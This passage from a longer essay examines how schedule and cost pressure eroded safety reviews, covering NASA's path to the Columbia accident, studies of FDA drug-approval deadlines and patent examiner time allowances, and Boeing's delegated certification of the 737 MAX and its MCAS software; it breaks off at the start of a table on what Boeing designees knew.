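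The organisational reforms did not last as well. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the official inquiry on NASA as an organisation, concluded that several habits from before Challenger had returned by 2003. They included a lack of concern about unexpected damage, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure.

### What happened to the reforms

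The Rogers Commission had asked NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

NASA began cutting the shuttle budget in 1991, aiming to save 3% to 5% every year, partly because of a belief that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and built up too many layers of inspection. From 1994, the White House budget office also made NASA cover any overspending on the International Space Station from its human spaceflight budget, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. Over a decade the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power. Its workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA for most of this period, said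 in 1994 that warnings about the effect of cuts on shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap".

In March 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". It recommended handing operations to a single contractor, with much less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organisation. NASA's own safety advisory panel answered that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the launch site, wrote to President Clinton to defend the practice of having government and contractor teams check each other's work. He said the practice was expensive but was the main reason for the shuttle's success.

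NASA followed Kraft's advice and signed a contract in 1996 with United Space Alliance, a company formed by two of its largest contractors. The company had to meet a series of safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee. It could then earn money for launching on time, among other things, and it kept 35% of any savings. That year Goldin also returned control of the programme to Houston. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, objected that this restored the flawed structure from before Challenger, and resigned when he lost the argument.

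It's hard to say how much harm the cuts did. Two reviews in 1994 judged the early ones reasonable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself made the shuttle more dangerous, but it found that the new arrangement made communication harder. NASA decided in 2000 that it had cut too many staff and started hiring again. But a plan to spend $1.8 billion on shuttle upgrades over five years shrank by a third within a year, because the shuttle cost more to operate than expected and its budget was fixed.

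### The Node 2 date

By January 2001 the space station was $4 billion over budget. The White House limited it to a reduced design whose last American piece was Node 2, a connecting module to which Europe and Japan would attach their laboratories. In November 2001 Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House budget office, told Congress that NASA had two years to show it could manage the project. If NASA failed, the station would grow no further. He said this strategy "places the burden of proof on NASA performance". A week later President Bush nominated him to run NASA.

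Planners chose 19 February 2004 as the launch date for Node 2 by assuming four shuttle flights a year. By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA approved it. During 2002 various problems delayed flights and assembly work, but the date did not change. To meet it, NASA then had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months, a rate of more than seven a year.

Headquarters sent managers a screen saver with a clock counting down to the Node 2 launch date. Staff found it funny because they thought nobody could meet the date. The shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe every month, and typically more than half their slides dealt with the days of margin left before the launch. A chart from December 2002 lists ways the shuttle programme had been regaining time, including reducing structural inspection requirements and deferring other requirements. Options for the months ahead included working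 through the holidays and adding a third shift. The station programme was also cutting back some of its testing.

Several NASA employees raised the date with the investigators unprompted. One said it seemed arbitrary and could not see why "at all costs we were marching to this date". Others were becoming worried about safety. When the investigators asked whether there had been undue pressure, various senior managers firmly said no. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with the workforce, and the slides support its judgment about where management's attention was. They are weaker evidence about the accident, since none of the shortcuts on the December chart involved foam.

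### Twenty years of foam

NASA covered the shuttle's external tank with insulating foam because the fuel inside was cold enough to form thick ice on bare metal. The original specification allowed the critical part of the tank to shed no debris except what normal heating wore away. It required the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris exceeded both limits, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Debris hit the shuttle on every later flight.

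Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of hand-shaped foam where struts joined the orbiter to the tank. NASA's response to debris loosened over the years:

- In 1983 a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off the ramp. NASA logged an *in-flight anomaly*, which meant that someone had to fix the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. Staff closed the anomaly after they had repaired the tiles, and their paperwork did not mention any correction to the foam.
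- In December 1988 debris, probably from a booster's nose cap, damaged the shuttle Atlantis in 707 places and knocked off a tile. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the commander later said that the heat might otherwise have burned through.
- In March 1992 NASA launched for the first time with a foam anomaly still open. On a flight that June, foam gouged the largest area of tile damage yet. One office later closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk" while another wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". The first phrase admits a danger and the second denies it.
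- A shuttle launched in November 1997 returned with 308 hits, many more than usual. NASA flew nine more missions while it tried out remedies, and closed the anomaly once shedding was down to an "acceptable level", which was about what it had been before.

The amount of foam that came off stayed fairly constant over the shuttle's lifetime, so the foam was no more dangerous at the end of this period than at the start. But NASA had changed how much it required of itself before the next launch.

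NASA had had an estimate of the danger since 1990, when Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback calculated that tile damage would destroy a shuttle on about one flight in 1,000, with debris responsible for about 40% of that risk. They also found that 15% of the tiles carried about 85% of the risk, so NASA could use the study to decide where to concentrate its protection. NASA praised the work, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board judged that the agency never made full use of it. Doing so might not have saved Columbia, because the study dealt with tiles and the foam that destroyed the shuttle struck a carbon panel on the edge of the wing.

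### The decision to keep flying

On 7 October 2002, during shuttle flight STS-112, a piece of the left bipod ramp about a foot long broke off and gouged the insulation on one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every other bipod loss it knew of. The programme requirements control board, led by shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore, declined. Instead, it told the tank project to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December. The next shuttle was due to launch before then, on 10 November, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. NASA had therefore scheduled two more missions before it would have an answer.

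If the November flight had slipped past early December, the space station crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the Node 2 date "appears to have influenced" the decision. The Board's cautious wording is justified because managers had treated foam as a maintenance problem for a decade before NASA set that date.

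At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank project argued for flying. It stated in its slides that foam had never yet caused dangerous damage and, wrongly, that the ramp's design had not changed. The headquarters safety office, which NASA had set up after Challenger, put the chance that the ramp would lose no foam at 99%. It had counted only the flights since the last loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses. It had also treated the two ramps alike, although foam had only been seen coming off the left one.

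In a fuller count that excludes Columbia's final flight, the left ramp had lost foam on six of the 71 flights with usable pictures, or about 8%. Two of the six losses were visible in NASA's own images, but nobody had noticed them. At that rate, the chance of at least one more foam loss over the next two flights was about 16%, compared with the roughly 2% implied by the safety office's figure.

O'Connor, who had returned to NASA as head of safety, questioned the reasoning at the October review, and the participants changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". The new label was more accurate, but NASA changed nothing on the tank and did not update its hazard analysis. Because the October loss was classified only as an "action", the rules did not require anyone to mention it at Columbia's own readiness review, and the documents from that review contain no discussion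 of it. O-ring erosion had stayed out of NASA's anomaly reports in much the same way.

### Three requests for pictures

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, photo analysts noticed the next morning that debris had struck the shuttle. The films showed a large piece hitting the left wing but did not show the damage. Columbia carried no robotic arm, so the crew could not repeat the inspection of 1988, but the Defense Department had equipment that might have photographed the wing in orbit.

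NASA and contractor staff tried to get such pictures three times, each by a different route. The head of the photo group asked a shuttle manager at the launch site. A contractor's manager went through the integration office in Houston. Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers analysing the strike, asked his own superiors in the engineering directorate. The Defense Department had begun to respond when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the effort on 22 January. She had asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures and found nobody who did, but she had not asked the engineers analysing the strike.

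Those engineers then heard that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures, which meant Rocha's team had to prove danger before it could get the evidence. This left them in a weaker position than Thiokol's engineers in 1986, who had recommended against launching and whom managers had to argue out of it.

Ham had attended the October review. On 21 January she wrote to Dittemore that the reasoning for flying after the earlier foam loss was "lousy then and still is". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board inferred that she was thinking about the next flight. If the reasoning failed, NASA's rules would delay that flight, and Node 2 might slip with it. This is the closest link between the deadline and the decisions made while Columbia was in orbit, though it depends on the inference about what Ham was thinking. Managers also did without pictures because they believed nothing could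 be done for the crew anyway. The investigators later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

### The case for a technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam. It thought the safety office had failed for structural reasons, which more staff or firmer instructions would not fix. Headquarters could not give orders to the safety staff at the centres, who depended on the shuttle programme for money. They also had little capacity to do their own analysis, so they mostly relied on the programme's.

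As a remedy, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended a technical authority that would control requirements and waivers. Its other duties closely matched what had gone wrong. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, which would have taken the October decision away from Dittemore's control board. It would also track trends, maintain the hazard analyses and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly. The investigators separately recommended giving the headquarters safety office the direct line authority that the Rogers Commission had asked for 17 years earlier.

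Goldin had worked from the opposite theory. Drawing on the management writer W. Edwards Deming, he held that internal checks and balances are unnecessary and sometimes harmful, and that the people who do the work should be responsible for its quality. The theory has some merit, since an engineer who knows that someone else will check the work may be less careful in checking it. But it assumes that the people doing the work can recognise poor quality, and by 2002 people on the tank project sincerely regarded foam loss as normal.

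### Two models of how margins disappear

Two general models, both older than the Columbia accident, describe how a competent organisation can reach this point.

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken (1988), two management scholars, studied Challenger and described "fine-tuning the odds until something breaks". Engineers build in a safety margin because they are unsure how a system will behave. When the system works repeatedly, managers conclude that part of the margin was unnecessary and cut it to save money or improve performance. If the system works again, the cut seems justified, which encourages managers to make another. Each cut is small and looks like learning from experience. The cuts continue until the system fails, because only a failure shows that the last one went too far.

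If the model is right, organisations should trim margins faster as successes accumulate and restore them after a failure. Long runs of success without such trimming would count against the model, as would cuts unrelated to the record. NASA's history fits only partly. The agency restored margins after Challenger, and Kraft's committee argued from the shuttle's record that it needed less oversight. But the budget cuts were steepest in the early 1990s and slowed as successes accumulated, and much of the pressure came from politicians who wanted to balance the federal budget. The foam fits even less well, because the tank had violated its specification since the first flight and nobody had trimmed a margin there.

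The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen put more weight on pressure than on success. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers favour the cheaper ones and workers favour the easier ones, so practice drifts away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

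Multiple safeguards can hide this drift. If one safeguard lapses while the others hold, nothing visible happens, so nobody learns how close the boundary is. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each made sensible economies without seeing what the others were doing. He thinks safety campaigns help only while they keep pushing against the drift. He prefers to make the boundary visible to the people working near it, and he warns that excessive margins tend to erode unpredictably under pressure. The shuttle's ban on debris may be an example. Every flight broke the rule, so people could no longer use violations to judge how much danger the shuttle was in.

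An organisation whose practices did not change under lasting cost and workload pressure, despite no effort to keep them in place, would be evidence against Rasmussen's model. So would accidents caused by coincidences of unrelated failures. Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl and other disasters to argue that those were not coincidences, but a list of disasters can't show how many organisations drifted just as far without having one. The model is also hard to disprove, because a defender can attribute any organisation's continued safety to some opposing pressure. A fair test would require measuring the pressures and the distance to the safety boundary before knowing the outcome.

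The Columbia case can't show which model is better, because NASA had a long run of successes and a shrinking budget in the same years. Separating their effects would require cases in which the deadline changed while the reviewers' past record stayed the same.

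## 1992 to 2017: measured effects of review deadlines on drugs and patents

The space shuttle flew 113 times through Columbia's last mission, and 111 of those flights returned. Those 111 went through much the same reviews as the two that didn't, often with a target date to meet, but no commission spent months examining their paperwork.

Studying only disasters creates a selection problem. If nine in ten launch reviews take place under schedule pressure, and the pressure makes no difference, about nine in ten disasters will still follow a review under pressure. To learn whether pressure matters, researchers have to compare how often hurried and unhurried reviews go wrong. This requires hundreds of similar decisions, with a record of how long each took and how it turned out. Drug regulators and patent offices keep such records.

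### A review clock for new drugs

Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding on a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that funded more reviewers, and in return the FDA worked to deadlines. It had six months for a priority drug, meaning one that clearly improves on existing treatments or has no satisfactory alternative, and 12 months for a standard drug. After 1997 the limit for standard drugs fell to ten months.

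The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that approvals should bunch in the last weeks before the deadline because the agency can still count the drug towards its annual target, and because a late decision is easier to see than a poor one. Once the deadline has passed, the drug can't count towards the target, so the agency has less reason to hurry.

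A test for bunching used 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of review, the rate at which the agency approved the drugs still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, the rate for priority drugs was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, there was no such peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the rate jumped in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after the deadline moved to ten. That shift is hard to explain except by the deadline, though the fall after month 10 was small enough to be chance.

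### The 2008 study and the FDA's objections

Bunching approvals before a deadline does no harm in itself if the reviewers have finished their work. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the reviewers had. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, they examined 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. The FDA had approved 97 of them in the two months before the deadline. The other 216, approved at any other point in the review, served as the comparison group.

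The main safety outcomes were withdrawal from the market and a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug's label. Of the 97 near-deadline drugs, 14 (14%) had at least one of these outcomes, compared with seven of the 216 others (3%). The odds were about five times as high for the near-deadline drugs. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2 to 13 times, because only 21 drugs in the sample had either outcome.

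Carpenter said nobody could take a single case and show that "an extra two months would have made the difference", which is why the comparison has to include many drugs. He did not claim to know that the FDA had rushed any particular one. Nor can anyone show that more time would have made the difference in any single shuttle accident.

The FDA disputed the data, saying it could not reproduce the numbers and that its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at its drug centre, said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. That is hard to reconcile with the study, which placed fewer than a third of them there. The disagreement mattered because moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the result.

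In July Carpenter published a correction. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. He put his raw data online with a 151-page memo. In the new figures, which ran to 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

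The correction weakened the finding but did not remove it. The rate for near-deadline drugs hardly changed, but the rate for the others rose from 3% to 5%, and the odds ratio fell to a little over 3. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 8, based on counts inferred from the rounded percentages. FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues disputed the study in the same journal. In 2017, Nardinelli and one of those colleagues helped write another paper, in *Drug Safety*, that challenged the study's robustness.

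Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, denied that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said, describing the deadlines as guidelines. A spokesman added that earlier in 2008 the head of new drug reviews had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary. This supports her account of the agency that year, but also suggests that managers had previously felt less free to miss deadlines.

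### More outcomes and a possible mechanism

The 2012 follow-up covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease each drug treats, the drug's priority status, the number of drugs already available for that disease, the company's experience and the year. The intervals below are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds ratio for drugs approved within two months before the deadline | 95% interval |
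|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The last of these could easily be due to chance. It is also the least direct measure of safety, since companies often drop a dosage form because few doctors prescribe it. Near-deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. The follow-up is not an independent replication, because Carpenter led both studies and the samples overlap heavily.

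Nobody assigned drugs to the deadline at random. A simple application may be approved early, while one that raises doubts may stay under review until the last month. If so, the doubts would explain the later problems, not the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by matching near-deadline drugs with similar ones approved at other times, but they acknowledge that no such method removes it. The makeup of the comparison group counts against this explanation, because it includes drugs approved after the deadline. Those drugs presumably raised doubts too and, if doubts were all that mattered, should have increased the group's rate of problems.

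If the deadline does cause harm, it most likely does so at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they had too little time for these steps. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely than earlier ones to go before an advisory committee. Among these drugs, near-deadline ones also seemed less likely to go before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If so, a hurried FDA may often be right to approve a drug but leave a danger off its label.

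### Deadlines that nobody set

A newer study avoids part of the dispute by looking at dates with no legal force. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months, though none had a formal end-of-year quota. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. Neither holiday had that effect elsewhere. Cohen, Gurun and Li think officials like to finish pending work before a break.

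Drugs approved in December later attracted about 20% more reports of harmful effects in both America and Europe, though the American estimate is statistically weaker. The difference remained when Cohen and colleagues allowed for how widely Americans used each drug, which matters because drugs taken by more people collect more reports. December drugs were no more novel than others. Companies did not seem to be timing risky applications for a lenient month, since drugs whose official deadline fell in December had no more reports than usual. December drugs attracted even more reports when regulators approved an unusually large share of the year's drugs that month.

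These results support the idea that hurried approvals are less careful, but they don't settle the argument over the FDA's official deadlines, because they involve different dates and a different measure of harm.

### Patent examiners with less time

The drug studies compare different drugs, whereas *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) compares the same reviewer with more time and with less. It can do this because the US Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them. For an application in compound tools, one of the simplest fields, an examiner gets 19.7 hours at grade GS-7 and 10.2 hours at GS-14. Each promotion between those grades cuts the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%.

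The law also presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a reason for refusing a patent has to grant it. Finding a reason takes time, especially for an "obviousness" rejection, in which the examiner combines several earlier inventions to show that the new one was an obvious step. This suggests that examiners with less time will grant more patents.

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications that the Patent Office decided by July 2012 and matched them to about 9,000 examiners. Several features of the office helped them isolate the effect of time:

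- They followed each examiner through successive promotions, so a lenient person who happened to rise quickly could not produce the result.
- Supervisors generally hand out applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners don't get the easy ones.
- Examiners reach a given grade after different numbers of years, which makes it possible to separate promotion from experience.
- The two highest promotions also let examiners sign decisions without a colleague's review, but the earlier ones cut their hours without changing that.

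Grant rates went up at every promotion. The average examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or about 10 points higher after adjusting for years of experience. The overall grant rate in the data was 68%. Examiners with less time also made fewer obviousness rejections, and they contributed a smaller share of the earlier inventions cited in each patent, a sign that they had searched less.

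Frakes and Wasserman tested whether senior examiners grant more patents because they make more mistakes or because they are better at recognising sound applications. They looked at inventors who had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. After a promotion that cut an examiner's hours, the patents they granted were less likely to succeed at those offices, so the extra patents seem to have been weaker than average. In 2019, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* reported Frakes and Wasserman's estimate that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

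### What faster decisions are worth

Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and a good drug that arrives a year earlier helps people who would otherwise have gone without it. The studies of withdrawals and warnings leave out this benefit. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Cohen and colleagues similarly say that if regulators are normally too cautious, laxer reviews in December could leave patients better off. It would be odd, though, to relax the standard only at the end of the year.

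In 2008, Carpenter wanted Congress to rely less on deadlines and pay for many more reviewers. The user-fee law had both set deadlines and paid for more reviewers, so the fall in review times doesn't show how much the deadlines alone sped up reviews.

### From many reviews to a single launch

The patent study is good evidence that cutting a reviewer's time leads to more approvals when the reviewer has to justify a refusal, as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before Challenger launched. The drug studies can't test this because they leave out the drugs that the FDA turned down. They show clearly that deadlines change when a regulator decides, but they are much weaker evidence that hurried approvals turn out worse.

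None of these figures can be applied to spaceflight. The FDA can correct a mistake by strengthening a warning or taking the drug off the market, and Carpenter counted those corrections. NASA could not recall a shuttle after launch. Patent applications are also largely separate cases, while each shuttle review began with what earlier reviews had decided about the same hardware. The studies therefore measure how a shortage of time affects a single decision, and provide little evidence about Vaughan's normalization of deviance, which builds up over many decisions.

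These results help explain why people inside an organisation may not notice the harm. At Carpenter's corrected rates, a reviewer who approved ten drugs close to the deadline would have about a 20% chance of seeing no severe problem with any of them, compared with about 60% for ten drugs approved at other times. As with the shuttle's first 24 flights, a clean record could easily occur at either rate.

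## 2005 to 2019: Boeing's delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Under delegated certification, Boeing's own designees did much of the review work on the 737 MAX that government employees do at the FDA and the patent office. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plane on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, and on 10 March 2019, one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed after six minutes. The two crashes killed 346 people.

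On both flights, a faulty sensor fed false readings to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Transportation Department Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* nevertheless concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The review before the Challenger launch had also followed established procedure.

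Much of what is known about that process comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and minutes it quotes are stronger evidence than its judgments about people's motives.

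### Why the FAA delegates

The US government has used private individuals to examine and test aircraft since at least 1927. The FAA set up the current system in a 2005 rule, *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program*, explaining that the industry's needs were growing faster than the agency's resources. It cited a 1993 report by congressional auditors, which said that certification work had increased fivefold in 50 years. The FAA also said that delegated organisations made approvals as good as its own, and that using them let it concentrate on more critical matters.

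The rule created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Until then, the FAA had appointed many designees individually and used various older schemes for whole organisations. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company, which sets up a unit of two or more people to make approvals on the FAA's behalf. The FAA expected many individual designees at large manufacturers to join these units and give up their personal appointments. The company now chose and managed the people who approved its designs, and the FAA supervised the company.

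While doing delegated work, designees legally represented the FAA and were separate from their employer. The FAA could withdraw an authorisation at any time. The agency therefore denied that it was introducing any kind of self-certification, but a designee's salary and career still depended on the company.

Of the 36 people and organisations that commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it and 11 supported it. The opponents included United Airlines and two unions with members at the FAA. More than one commenter wanted the agency to hire inspectors instead. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association called the rule "a win-win situation" (GAMA, 2005). Both the unions and the manufacturers had an interest in who did the work.

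Beth Pasztor ran Boeing's ODA and was also the company's vice president for safety, security and compliance in commercial aircraft. The FAA supervised the unit through a dedicated office.

For the MAX, the FAA left so much of the analysis to Boeing that it did not do its own detailed study of MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash. An international panel of regulators examined the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that the FAA's "limited involvement" and poor awareness of MCAS had left it unable to judge Boeing's certification proposals properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. Delegation was meant to free the FAA's experts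 to work on critical systems, but it did not do so for MCAS.

### The A320neo and the simulator target

In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees the following month that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing should probably build an entirely new aircraft towards the end of the decade.

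That spring, the head of American Airlines reportedly called Boeing's chief executive to say American was about to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. When Boeing announced a 737 with new engines in August, it already had commitments for 496 of the planes. An industry analyst estimated that putting new engines on the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new design.

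Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted to move their pilots to the MAX cheaply. Boeing therefore set a design objective that these pilots would need only a computer course of 16 hours or less, with no simulator training. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken roughly 7% to 8% of its profit on a Southwest plane.

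Boeing also announced publicly in July 2014 that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that assumption. Two years later, the FAA gave provisional approval and estimated that the computer course would take about two hours. In March 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, wrote that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require a simulator. By then, requiring simulator training would have broken Boeing's promise to customers and raised their costs.

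Managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in a conference room, much like the screen saver that counted down to NASA's Node 2 launch. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called it an "excitement generator" and said it marked two milestones, the aircraft's first power-up and its first flight. Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to the plane's electronics have broken anything else.

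The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that cost, schedule and production pressures had undermined safety. Its evidence links MCAS more closely to Boeing's goal of avoiding simulator training for pilots than to any deadline. Boeing cut testing hours to save money, but the committee's account does not show that those hours would have exposed the problem with MCAS.

### How MCAS grew

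The MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down. It relied on a sensor that measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

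A Boeing design memo from November 2012 treated MCAS as a response to the nose pitching up at high speed. That month, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator faced an MCAS activation he had not commanded. He took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a pilot will respond within four seconds. One slow response can't establish how long a typical pilot would take, but a test pilot was presumably better prepared than an airline pilot who had never heard of MCAS. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

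By June 2013 Boeing employees were worried about how regulators would see the MCAS software. According to the minutes of a meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The employees decided to describe it as an addition to the 737's existing speed trim system. A designee agreed to the plan.

Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS took readings from only one, and both crashes began with false readings from a single sensor. In December 2015 a designee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and Boeing kept the design. Boeing had considered a failure in which one sensor stopped working and the other then gave false readings, but judged this too improbable to analyse.

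In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, so that the aircraft would handle well enough near a stall to meet the FAA's requirements. Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign. Boeing then failed to redo its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts of the system malfunctioned. The existing analysis applied to a weaker version of MCAS, much as NASA's Crater model had been built for debris far smaller than the foam that hit Columbia.

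Hours after the approval, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Teal himself told the investigators that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. This is an example of structural secrecy, since some of the most important facts did not reach the person signing off, even within the company that knew the design best.

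In June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot's adjustments during a test flight. A designee raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, but colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot fighting the system could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabiliser far out of position. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA (2021) listed reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

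### What an amended certificate leaves out

Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX under an amended type certificate, which extends an existing approval to a modified design, rather than as a new aircraft. The original approval dated from 1967, and the MAX was the 12th variation on it. Reviews for an amended certificate concentrate on the changes and the areas they affect. The international panel warned that reviewers could overlook how a seemingly small change affected the whole aircraft, including its crew.

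The approach also let Boeing keep older features. Most newly certified airliners since 1982 have had a central alerting system that shows pilots which faults to deal with first. The FAA gave Boeing an exception for the MAX, accepting that the system would be impractical and too expensive to install. Pilots facing several warnings at once therefore had less help sorting them out.

Experts disagree about whether a new certificate would have helped. A special advisory committee asked a wide range of people whether one would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and told the Transportation Department in 2020 that every expert had said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required more modern safety features.

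Both could be partly right. Reviewers might not have examined a new aircraft more closely, but they would have had to apply newer requirements. Even the advisory committee wanted future reviews to consider the combined effect of many changes on a crew's ability to manage the aircraft.

### What the designees knew

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in which Boeing designees had information that could have helped the FAA but apparently did not pass it on.

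| Information | What designees did |
|---|---|
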